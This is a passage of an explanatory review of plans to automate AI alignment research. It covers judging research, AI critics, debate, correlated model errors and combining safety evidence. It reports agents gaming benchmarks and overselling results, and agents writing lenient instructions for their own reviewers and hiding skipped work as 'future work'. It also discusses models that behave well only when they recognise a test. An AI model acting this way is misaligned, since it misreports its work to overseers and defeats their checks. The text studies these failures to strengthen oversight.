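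It would help if alignment needed little conceptual research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as top human alignment researchers mostly through experiments. That system could then run many more experiments on how to judge conceptual work. He accepts, though, that somebody would still have to combine very different pieces of evidence to judge the system's risk, which is partly a conceptual task.

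### The judgement behind a number

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, uses different categories. Empirical research means designing and running experiments. Conceptual research means working out what alignment is and how to achieve it. Direct alignment work means making a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

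He counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual work. In practice the same people usually design the measure and run the experiment, and designing the measure is often the hardest part. But he expects AI systems to be able to automate the rest of the experiment first, because it takes much the same skills as capabilities research.

On this view, people did a good deal of conceptual work for Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures when they chose the benchmarks. Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that an agent's method really raised a score, and 70% sure that a method that raises this score makes a model more honest. She should be about 67% sure that the method made the model more honest. If she reruns the experiment until she is 99% sure of the score, that figure rises only to about 69%. To get above 70%, she has to think harder about whether the score measures honesty.

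Cotton-Barratt warns that people may become better at building aligned systems than at measuring how aligned those systems are. If so, a team that picks whichever method scores highest could end up with a less aligned system than if it had followed its best understanding of how training works. He therefore thinks better measures deserve more attention than faster experiments, which he expects to arrive anyway.

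Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is more confident about existing measures. He names several areas in which researchers can now measure progress, including weak-to-strong training, where they use the performance gap recovered. A commenter replied that a team can certainly compute this figure, but that it probably doesn't reflect the hard problem it is meant to represent. The doubt is reasonable, because in Anthropic's first study a method that recovered most of the gap with small models brought no clear gain on a commercial one.

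### Is judging research easier than producing it?

The plan to automate alignment research depends heavily on Leike's claim that judging is easier. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) sets out the case in three steps:

1. People can often recognise good work that they could not do themselves. Spectators can tell who is winning a match, and shoppers can choose a phone without knowing how to build one.
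2. Assistance makes judging easier still. A programmer may never find a bug on her own, but she can confirm it once an assistant shows her the faulty line and an input that triggers it.
3. Alignment research is no exception. If it were, nobody could recognise a colleague's good idea without being able to come up with it independently.

Each example in the first step includes a way to detect poor work. A match has a score, and a shopper can try the phone. Leike himself said that chess is easy to judge because you only have to look at who won, but he doubted that anyone has a good system for judging economic policy.

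Some things in computer science are easier to produce than to check. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. A judge can avoid this problem by rejecting any program she can't follow and asking for a simpler one. This works well if the author is merely careless, but less well if training has rewarded an agent for whatever got past its judges, because the remaining errors will tend to be in work that looks simple.

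Leike's second step is most convincing for code, where an input that makes the program fail proves the bug is real. But suppose an assistant criticises a safety argument for assuming that the model can't recognise a test. The researcher then has to judge whether the argument makes that assumption and whether it matters, and her colleagues may disagree about both.

It is also much easier to confirm that a safety plan has a flaw, since one example is enough, than to confirm that it has none. Ruling out flaws means considering every situation the plan might meet, including those that neither the person checking it nor the assistant has thought of.

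As for the third step, people do recognise each other's good ideas. But Carlsmith points out that a researcher often has good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, so she can concentrate on honest mistakes. She may lack that evidence with an AI. If the AI has learned to produce whatever its judges like, her approval is weaker evidence that its work is good.

In the talk, Leike raised the objection that training could favour alignment proposals that look good to people but have fundamental flaws they would struggle to find. He said a core difficulty is knowing which tasks people can judge reliably with AI help, and he did not claim to have solved it.

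### The case that plausible but wrong work will get through

John Wentworth, a critic of the laboratories' plans, thinks this difficulty is the most likely route to disaster. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he calls the problem "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. His argument doesn't depend on an AI system having a hidden plan.

Wentworth imagines a laboratory that asks an early, roughly human-level AI system how to align a superintelligence and gets an answer that looks right but is wrong. The laboratory can't test the answer by building a superintelligence, since a failed test could kill everyone. Its alignment team has spent its time on present-day systems and doesn't understand the problem well enough to spot the error by reading. So the laboratory believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead. Wentworth thinks that asking the AI system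 to criticise or defend its own proposal may not help, because it is easier to find arguments that sound good to these particular researchers than to find a real solution.

The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were able to spot slop. They rejected both of the agents' papers and saw clearly what was wrong with them. But the papers reported experiments, and each reviewer had recently worked on the question the agent was studying. A team reading an argument about systems that don't exist yet has no experiments to examine and no recent work on the same question to draw on.

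Leike and Carlsmith both answer that people first need an AI system about as good as they are at alignment research, and don't have to check a plan for superintelligence at the start. Leike expects people to be able to read and understand the system's work because it is in their own field. That system, or a successor, can then work on the harder problem of planning for superintelligence. Wentworth replies that adding steps doesn't remove the difficulty, because each generation has to get the next one to do sound alignment research. A mistake that people accept early on could therefore affect everything after it.

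They also disagree about how much present-day research will apply to future AI systems. Wentworth expects most of it to fail after even fairly minor changes in how AI systems work. Carlsmith notes that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mainly through research they could test, and sees no decisive reason why alignment should be different. However, rocket engineers could lose some rockets and try again. If a test of a superintelligence could be fatal, more of the evidence has to come from experiments on weaker systems.

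### Training agents to investigate well

Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, replies to a related worry that he attributes to Wentworth and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI. He summarises it as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI trained on their judgements will repeat their mistakes. Grading answers is easier than producing them, but perhaps only slightly. In 2021 many people followed Yudkowsky's debate with Paul Christiano about how fast AI would take off, and were left unsure who was right. They might be just as unsure about an AI agent's arguments.

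Clymer answers that people don't need to know the right conclusion if they can recognise a good way of reaching one. They could grade how an agent responds to new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Graders should use questions on which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones such as whether guns should be legal. A developer could train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them study an important question together. Their conclusion would only have to be better than the one people would have reached without them.

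Grading agents on their reasoning deals fairly well with the worry that they will repeat people's opinions. It does less about the small advantage in grading, because graders can also misjudge reasoning. For example, an agent can learn to list uncertainties because graders like to see them.

The plan also assumes that good habits learned on questions people can grade will carry over to questions they can't. Clymer accepts that this assumption fails if the agents are badly misaligned to begin with, and he wants developers to test it. One critic in the comments objected that agents trained to look well behaved will look that way whether or not they are. A commenter also argued that an agent may be able to tell when it is doing original research, and so when nobody can grade its work.

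Some practical evidence supports the pessimists. Leike reports that his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite devoting much of its 2025 research on scalable oversight to them. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve.

Leike suggests ways to manage without good judgement. Agents could try many ideas, including ones that a more experienced researcher would skip, and people could then pick out the interesting findings and have agents replicate them several times. But replication doesn't help if every agent misunderstands what a test measures. Leike also says that decisions based on research taste take up very little of his team's time, but a ten-minute decision can determine whether the next month's work is worth doing.

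### When AI invents the method and people only test it

A team might hope to avoid these arguments by judging an AI-made alignment method only by its results. An agent would invent training methods. People would test each resulting model and accept the first method whose model passed, without needing to understand how the method worked.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI safety via debate, argues that letting an AI agent search for alignment methods and accepting whatever passes a set of tests saves less human work than it seems to. This procedure is itself an alignment method designed by people. Before they can trust it, they need a reason to believe that a model which passes the tests is safe, and they would need the same kind of reason for a training method they had invented themselves. Irving calls this "automation collapse", because the AI-made method collapses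 into a human-made one in terms of the assurance it needs.

Anthropic's first study illustrates what such a reason has to cover. A team that relied on a loose limit on submissions would have believed its tests were sound while agents were gaming them. It could not have discovered the gaming by running the same tests again.

Automation can still be useful under this argument, because agents may find methods much faster than people. Modest claims also need only a short argument from people. If a team only wants to say that a method reduced sycophancy in some small models, a hidden benchmark and a sensible explanation of what it measures may be enough. But to hand its research over to the resulting model, the team has to explain why the model's good behaviour in the tests would continue once the tests are over and it has more power.

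Once people write that explanation down, they may find it also supports a simpler design. Suppose a team plans to have an agent build elaborate traps for a model, assuming that any unsafe model would fall into at least one. The team could instead train an attacker model to rewrite ordinary conversations until the model being tested misbehaves. If the same assumption justifies both designs, the second is easier to analyse because it has fewer parts.

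People can avoid the collapse only if they also check the AI system's own reasoning about why its method works. The team then has to judge arguments again, so it should decide beforehand who will judge them and what evidence would be good enough. An agent might also overstate a danger by presenting a trap that a model falls into, even though the situation is so contrived that it would almost never occur.

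### Measuring research judgement

One way to measure judgement is to ask for predictions about experiments. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave language models pairs of research ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. All the test pairs came from papers published after the models' training data ended. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 other pairs and able to look up related papers got 77% of 1,585 pairs right. Leading models without that training did no better than guessing.

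On a set of pairs of ideas about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%, which is about chance. This casts some doubt on relying on experts to pick out good ideas by reading them. But somebody had thought both ideas in each pair worth testing, so the task was harder than telling a good idea from a hopeless one.

The system picked the better idea in 63.6% of pairs of unpublished ideas. If a team had 50 such pairs and could try only one idea from each, a system that accurate would let it choose the better idea about 32 times, compared with 25 by chance. That gain is useful for planning experiments but doesn't justify skipping them. The models tested are now well out of date. Anthropic's later comparison of next steps in research sessions isn't a direct update, because no experiment confirmed which step was better.

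Another approach is to see whether agents can rediscover results that were not in their training data. Clymer suggests withholding alignment research from 2020 to 2025 and checking how much of it the agents rediscover. Carlsmith proposes a version that also tests the human judges. In it, physicists who don't know string theory would use an AI system to try to reproduce recent string theory results that its developers had kept out of its training data.

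Properly withholding several years of research would mean training a new model on older data, which is expensive. A cheaper option is to use work that is not yet public, as Kirgis and colleagues did when they gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. Rediscovery tests are also biased toward the conclusion the field reached, so an agent with a better idea than the published one might get no credit for it.

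When there is no known result for an agent to rediscover, researchers can ask experts to rate its ideas. According to Leike, every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 3.7 has been good enough to pass the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives to job candidates. That suggests the models' ideas sound sensible to experts, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of whether those ideas would have worked.

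Carlsmith proposes several tests with firmer answers, but reports no results for them. Philosophers could supply narrow questions on which they do agree, such as whether an objection defeats a particular argument. Researchers could put a subtle mistake into a philosophical argument, find people who miss it, and see whether AI assistance helps them notice it. For forecasting, they could build a simulated society, ask an agent what will happen in it, and then run the simulation.

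Even if an agent scored well, the test questions would still differ from the ones the team cares about. Carlsmith suggests measuring how performance changes as questions get harder. If an agent trained only on easy forecasts also does well on harder ones, that is some evidence that it will do well on those too hard to check. The evidence is stronger if the questions differ only in difficulty. Success at predicting benchmark scores is little evidence that an agent can foresee how a much more capable model would behave.

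### What to do with an idea that may be wrong

A team can get some use out of an agent's idea before deciding whether it is true. The researcher from the start of this section has four pages in which the agent argues that a model which admits to unfinished coding work will also admit to harmful mistakes. The agent's main reason is that both kinds of admission depend on one general habit of reporting failure.

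She can treat this as a hypothesis and test what it predicts. If there is a single habit, training a model to admit unfinished work should also make it more likely to report, say, that it has deleted a colleague's data. She can set up that situation safely with dummy files. Before running the experiment, she writes down what result would count against the idea.

She can also ask a fresh copy of the agent for objections to the argument. An unreliable critic is still useful when each objection is quick to check. If it raises 20 objections that each take 15 minutes to check, and two are sound, she finds two real problems in five hours, which is a good use of time before a month-long project. If it raises no sound objection, she learns much less, because the critic may miss the same flaws as the first agent.

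Sometimes neither approach helps much, and she has two reasonable arguments for opposite conclusions. She can then ask what each side expects to see long before anyone puts the model in charge of a research programme. Perhaps one side predicts that the model's honesty will decline gradually as its tasks get longer, while the other predicts no change. Testing the model on tasks lasting an hour, a day and a week would begin to show which prediction is right.

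If nobody can think of an observation that would show which of the two is right, the team should look for a decision that is acceptable either way. It could let the model run experiments but keep independent records of what it does, so that the team can discover a harmful mistake even if the model doesn't report it. The team loses some time if the agent's argument was correct, but it will still find out about the deleted data if the argument was wrong.

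## Using AI to review AI research

A team whose agents write twenty such arguments a week cannot spend a day reviewing each one, but it can use other AI systems to help. Researchers call this scalable oversight when the aim is to let people judge work they could not judge alone.

People may not strictly need AI to review AI research yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (late 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, and that AI help was useful mainly because there was so much to review. He expects direct review to become unreliable once models are smarter than their reviewers. By then, a team would need to know which kinds of AI help work.

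### A critic that lists faults

The simplest helper is a critic, which takes a piece of work, preferably with its code and logs, and returns a list of possible faults with evidence for each. As Leike argued, a researcher can usually confirm a listed fault more easily than she could find it herself.

An AI critic can waste a human reviewer's time by reporting faults that aren't there. It can also miss real faults, and then its short list of faults makes bad work look good.

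In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from AI agents that could read each paper's supplementary files and code. The scientists judged 60.0% of the criticisms from an agent running GPT-5.2 to be correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's best human reviewer.

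The agent's criticisms were correct less often than the best human reviewer's (86.2% against 92.3%), but its correct criticisms were more often important. The agents could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make as many as they liked. This limit may have helped the agents' average by leaving less room for minor points.

The AI and human reviewers also noticed different things. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. But the three AI reviewers in the study together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points.

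In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people judged whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. People working alone got 75.1% right, and an AI fact-checker got 87.7%. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using the people's votes on those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy.

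The researchers then gave people various kinds of help with the 280 sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied too much on the fact-checker. The dermatology trial described earlier did not test showing people evidence without a verdict. These results suggest that a research critic should point to the line of code or the log entry and leave out its assessment of the work.

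The benefit may not last, since even the evidence stopped helping participants as they gained practice. As in the earlier studies of people working with AI, participants contributed only where they were still better than the AI.

### Verdicts on whole papers

AI reviewers are much less useful when they have to decide whether to accept a paper. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested several review methods on submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Measured against the recorded decisions at the real acceptance rate, only one method was more accurate than rejecting every paper, by 0.3 percentage points. Rejecting every paper is harder to beat than it sounds, because at a conference that accepts 30% of papers it is right 70% of the time.

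Human verdicts are also an unreliable standard. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite two experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

A better test is whether AI reviewers react to work known to be unsound. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, edited nearly 150 papers so that the conclusions no longer followed from the results. One edit changed a claim that a system beat certain earlier methods to say that it beat all existing models. On average, the edits had no significant effect on the reviews' scores, tone or attention to soundness.

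A reviewer could have mentioned the fault in one sentence and otherwise written the same review, and these averages might not show it. The systems are also old. In the planted-error tests described earlier, the best AI reviewer of 2026 caught 81% of the errors in machine-learning papers. Results still vary widely between systems. *PRISM* (2026) found that most of the AI reviewers it tested identified fewer critical flaws than human experts did, while one, Reviewer2, identified 59% to 68% of them.

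An AI reviewer may accept a paper even after noticing a problem with it. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers with made-up results, often after raising concerns about the papers' integrity. A team should follow up the concerns in an AI review and give the final score little weight.

An AI reviewer's score can also depend on whether a human or an AI wrote the paper. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than comparable human-written ones. The researchers then showed human annotators the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in favour of the AI-written paper. The annotators preferred the human-written paper in 57% of their judgements and the AI-written one in 33%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, AI and human reviewers probably disagree less on a typical pair.

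Part of the problem is that a finished paper leaves out much of what a reviewer needs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, an AI checker reviewing research by AI agents did about as well as guessing when it had only the paper, and much better when it also had the logs and code.

### When agents review other agents' projects

Greenblatt, who in the Redwood Research post described agents overselling their work, also used separate copies of Claude to review the work of long-running agents. On fairly simple projects, a reviewer gave a reasonable picture of the work if he told it to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions. On harder projects, he kept seeing four problems.

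When an agent launched its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote lenient instructions that led to a much less serious review. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that the agents picked up a general habit of playing down problems in training.

Some reviewers also believed misleading write-ups and accepted that an agent had achieved something when it hadn't, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact kind of cheating the agent had used. When an agent skipped part of a task but called the gap "future work" or a documented limitation, the reviewer often let it pass.

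As a result, a reviewer's rating could be only weakly related to how much an agent had achieved. Runs in which the agent cheated and exaggerated got less done but looked better. If a team launches ten runs and keeps the one with the highest rating, it may be selecting for exaggeration.

Finally, reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when they hadn't been told to look for a specific kind. Telling a reviewer to "review this project carefully" is less effective than telling them to check whether the agent reran an unchanged method and reported only its best score.

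Greenblatt gives no counts, so we can't tell from his account how common these problems are, but the precautions take little effort. The researcher can write the reviewer's instructions herself, list the known ways of cheating, and give the reviewer the code and logs before the write-up. She will still be vulnerable to tricks that aren't on her list, and the agents in Anthropic's first study found several that nobody had predicted.

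### Splitting a judgement into smaller ones

A reviewer who has to judge a whole project at once can easily give too much weight to how well it reads. Decomposition avoids this by having an AI system split one large question into several smaller ones, each with the relevant evidence. People or other AI systems answer the smaller questions, and the answers together support a conclusion about the whole project.

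Suppose the question is whether an experiment shows that a training method makes chatbots more honest. An AI system might split it into four:

- Did both chatbots get the same questions and settings?
- Were any test questions in the training data?
- Did the scoring code treat vague replies the same way for both?
- Would a more honest chatbot score higher on this test?

The researcher can settle the first three from the files in about an hour and spend the rest of the day on the fourth.

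The fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study worked in a similar way. It divided each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence on each, selected quotations and rated the claims one by one. The study measured the fact-checker as a whole, so it doesn't show how much dividing the sentences contributed.

Decomposition fails if the list omits a question that matters. In this example, nobody asks whether the method made the chatbot worse at anything else. Small errors also add up. If a conclusion depends on 20 points and reviewers have an independent 95% chance of judging each one correctly, they have a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

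A deeper objection is that the smaller judgements may still be fuzzy. Experts could disagree as much about whether an honest chatbot would score higher on a test as about whether the experiment shows honesty, even though the first question is narrower. The ratings by the 45 scientists support this worry. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% on whether it was important, even though each criticism concerned a single point in a paper. Some of the agreement on correctness would have arisen by chance, because most of the criticisms were correct.

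Defenders of decomposition can reply that each smaller judgement doesn't have to be clear-cut, only easier than the whole. This is a good reason to split a question. Once the three factual points are settled, two people who disagree about the experiment can see that their disagreement is about the test, and they may think of a further experiment that would help.

But the reply doesn't guarantee an answer good enough to act on. The conclusion can't be more certain than its least certain part, as in the earlier example of a score meant to measure honesty. And if reviewers share a wrong idea of honesty, they will answer the fourth question wrongly, however small it is.

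### Debate

In debate, two AI systems defend different answers and narrow their dispute to one point, as in the million-step calculation described earlier. The judge decides the debate by ruling on that point, so she doesn't have to answer every small question.

Suppose one copy of an agent argues that the reminder in the earlier experiment made a coding agent more honest, and another copy argues that it didn't. They agree on the number of runs and on what the logs contain. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about whether a remark such as "further testing may help" admits that work is unfinished. The researcher reads some of those remarks and decides whether they do.

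Theorists have studied how much human judgement a debate needs. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats the human judge as a source of yes-or-no answers and looks for debate rules that settle large problems with few questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how much of the transcript the judge has to inspect and shows that a small part can be enough even for complex problems. These results assume that the question has an exact mathematical form, which few research disputes do.

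Debate can fail when both debaters make the same mistake, and it has three other main weaknesses. A debater may learn to exploit the judge's biases, which researchers call judge hacking. It may also build an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. And some disputes never narrow to one point because they depend on how to weigh many pieces of weak evidence.

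### Trials of debate with human judges

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development they were unlikely to know well, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

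Participants' accuracy started low partly by design, because about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. After the debate, it was still not far above the 50% expected by chance. Among participants who talked to a single AI adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the adviser didn't help.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same pattern in an earlier trial with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

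As Recchia and colleagues explain, the single adviser in such trials has to argue for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time. A critic that tries to be accurate should do better, so the single adviser is a harsh comparison. A judge who hears only this adviser is in a position closer to that of a researcher who reads only the report of the agent that did the work. Recchia and colleagues also cite a study in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the advisers were right.

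Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. In the COVID-19 trial, AI judges that imitated the human participants were 78.5% accurate with debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves.

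Debate also has limits that a better judge won't remove. Carro and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes a 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the gap grew.

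Every question people were asked in these two trials had a known answer. A dispute about what an experiment means for a future model would be harder to judge, and 100 words per turn might not be enough to explain it.

### Shared blind spots

Critics and decomposition, like debate, work less well if the AI systems involved make the same mistakes.

Different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of results, from 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

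More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for those models' accuracy. Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models would all disagree with a wrong key. The trend is still worrying for a team that plans to have each generation of models review the next.

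Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked a panel of nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

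A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two reviewers accept the same wrong claim. If their miss rates are *b*₁ and *b*₂ and the correlation between their misses is *r*, they both miss a share of

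*b*₁*b*₂ + *r*√(*b*₁(1 − *b*₁)*b*₂(1 − *b*₂))

of the wrong claims. Take the earlier example in which 400 of an agent's 1,000 analyses are wrong and the first reviewer misses 20% of those, or 80. To keep the sums simple, suppose that reviewers never reject a right analysis. The table shows what different second reviewers add.

| Second reviewer | Wrong analyses that pass both | Confidence after both pass |
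|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 88% |
| Misses the same 20% | 80 | 88% |
| Misses 20%, correlation 0.36 | 39 | 94% |
| Misses 20%, correlation 0.26 | 33 | 95% |
| Misses 10%, correlation 0.36 | 25 | 96% |
| Misses 20%, independently | 16 | 97% |

A second reviewer that misses the same errors as the first adds nothing, however good it is. The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, who applied simple detectors to the internal activity of 15 models to tell whether each model treated a claim as true. The correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. This difference hardly mattered in their data, where both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of detector, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

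The table suggests that a team choosing a second AI reviewer should usually care more about the reviewer's miss rate than about which company made it. However, the correlations come from short factual claims. They could be higher for an agent's research if the agent's training has already removed the errors that AI reviewers catch.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A researcher can separately ask two reviewers whether the new method beat the old one and whether the old one beat the new. If both reviewers say yes to both questions, they must share at least one error. In the study, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. This method can't detect the rest, because both models were consistently wrong.

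A human reviewer is more likely than a second AI reviewer to notice different problems from the first. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, when criticisms were compared in pairs, two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with about 5% for an AI and a human. So if a team can get two reviews of an agent's project, one from a person and one from an AI system will probably cover more problems than two from AI systems.

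## Combining many findings into one safety judgement

A review covers one project at a time, but a team deciding whether to use a new model has to combine findings from many projects into an overall safety assessment. The team can get this wrong even if every project is sound, because ten studies that depend on the same doubtful assumption are much weaker evidence than ten that don't.

### Why a careful team could still be wrong

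Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could convince a team that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is sabotaging the work. Their argument has six steps:

1. The research has to end in an assessment of the next system that is calibrated and shows a low risk.
2. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced system is aligned, so researchers study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and weaker models.
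3. People often misjudge how much a stand-in reveals. Agents trained on those judgements repeat the mistakes, so some individual results are wrong.
4. The doubts about different results overlap. If the team combines the results as though they were independent, the assessment can be badly wrong even when no single result is.
5. Errors are harder to find in AI-made research than in human research.
6. The team can't safely wait for the system's behaviour to expose an error.

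The paper sets aside two other ways to fail. A scheming agent might sabotage the research, or the research might find no way to align the next system, in which case the team at least knows that it has failed.

Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment of their own, so their argument is only as strong as the support for each step. Steps 2 and 6 are hard to dispute for a system that could do serious harm. Step 3 has some support from Anthropic's first study, in which researchers failed to predict how agents would game the score. Step 4 is arithmetic, as the example below shows. Step 5 is the most open to question.

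For now, people choose the measures and do most of the work of combining findings. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over both jobs gradually, until people act like a funding body that judges the results of its grants. If an agent designs a measure with a hidden flaw, every later study that tries to improve scores on that measure will inherit the flaw.

### Whether errors in AI-made research are harder to find

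Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for step 5, including optimisation pressure, which selects for errors that reviewers miss. Mahmud's hardware test is some evidence for this, since reviewers missed genuine AI-written bugs more often than artificial ones. But those reviewers were AI models, and the test included no bugs written by people. Human researchers also write to please referees and funders, so they differ from AI systems only in how strong this pressure is, and nobody seems to have measured the difference.

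Agents may also make alien mistakes, such as the revealing file name mentioned earlier. More subtly, a model under test might recognise another model's writing, since models can sometimes identify an author from slight clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check for. AI and human reviewers notice different faults, so agents plausibly make different mistakes from people too. We can still only guess how often such mistakes matter, and they aren't always hard to catch. Once someone has noticed the file-name problem, a short script can check every later experiment for it.

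The reason with the most direct evidence is that agents with similar weights and training will tend to make the same mistakes. The studies in the previous section found that even different models often do. However, those studies compared models with each other, not with human researchers, who can also share a wrong assumption for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

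A large volume of research makes overlaps between studies harder to trace. Ten studies form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500, too many to compare by hand. Agents produce more research, but this won't necessarily hide more errors. A program can list every study that used a particular dataset, and a team could use some of the agents' extra capacity to replicate studies.

The last reason is that aligning a superintelligent system may require arguments that people can't follow. This is conjecture, since no such system exists yet. The closest example is the AI-written mathematics of autumn 2026. Lean could check many of those proofs before specialists understood them, but no program can check an argument about what an honesty test shows.

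The paper's conclusion doesn't depend on all five reasons. Even if AI-made errors were no harder to find than human ones, some would go undetected, and the team would still have to combine results that share some of the same uncertainties.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Suppose ten studies test whether a new model is safe. Each study passes a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, so each pass multiplies the odds of safety by three. If the studies are independent, ten passes multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000. A team that started at even odds should then be 99.998% confident that the model is safe.

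Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model can't tell a test from real use. There is a 20% chance that this is false, in which case an unsafe model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and passes each study with probability 0.9. The probability of ten passes is then

- 0.9^10, or about 0.349, if the model is safe
- 0.8 × 0.3^10 + 0.2 × 0.9^10, or about 0.070, if it is unsafe.

The first figure is only about five times the second, so the team should be 83% confident.

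| Studies passed | Odds of safety if independent | Confidence | Odds with the shared assumption | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 4.4 to 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% | 4.9 to 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 59,000 to 1 | 99.998% | 5 to 1 | 83% |

After the first few studies, further passes add little evidence that the model is safe. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, however many studies the team runs, and if it is false, an unsafe model can pass them all. The odds that the model is safe therefore can't rise above 1/0.2, or 5 to 1.

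Most of the loss in the strength of the evidence comes from the studies sharing the same assumption. If each study had its own assumption, with an independent 20% chance of being false, ten passes would still favour safety by about 2,000 to 1.

A perfect record should also make the team more suspicious of the assumption. The team would expect ten passes from a safe model, but also from an unsafe one that recognises tests. In this example, the ten passes raise the probability that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%.

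The team would do better to test the assumption than to run an eleventh study that depends on it. If the team could reduce the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2% before running the ten studies, ten passes would favour safety by 50 to 1, and the team's confidence in safety would be 98%.

Shared assumptions can also be theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

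### How many independent studies ten are worth

A similar problem arises when each study produces an estimate, such as how often a model misbehaves, and the team takes the average. If *n* estimates are equally precise and every pair has correlation *r* between its errors, their average is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

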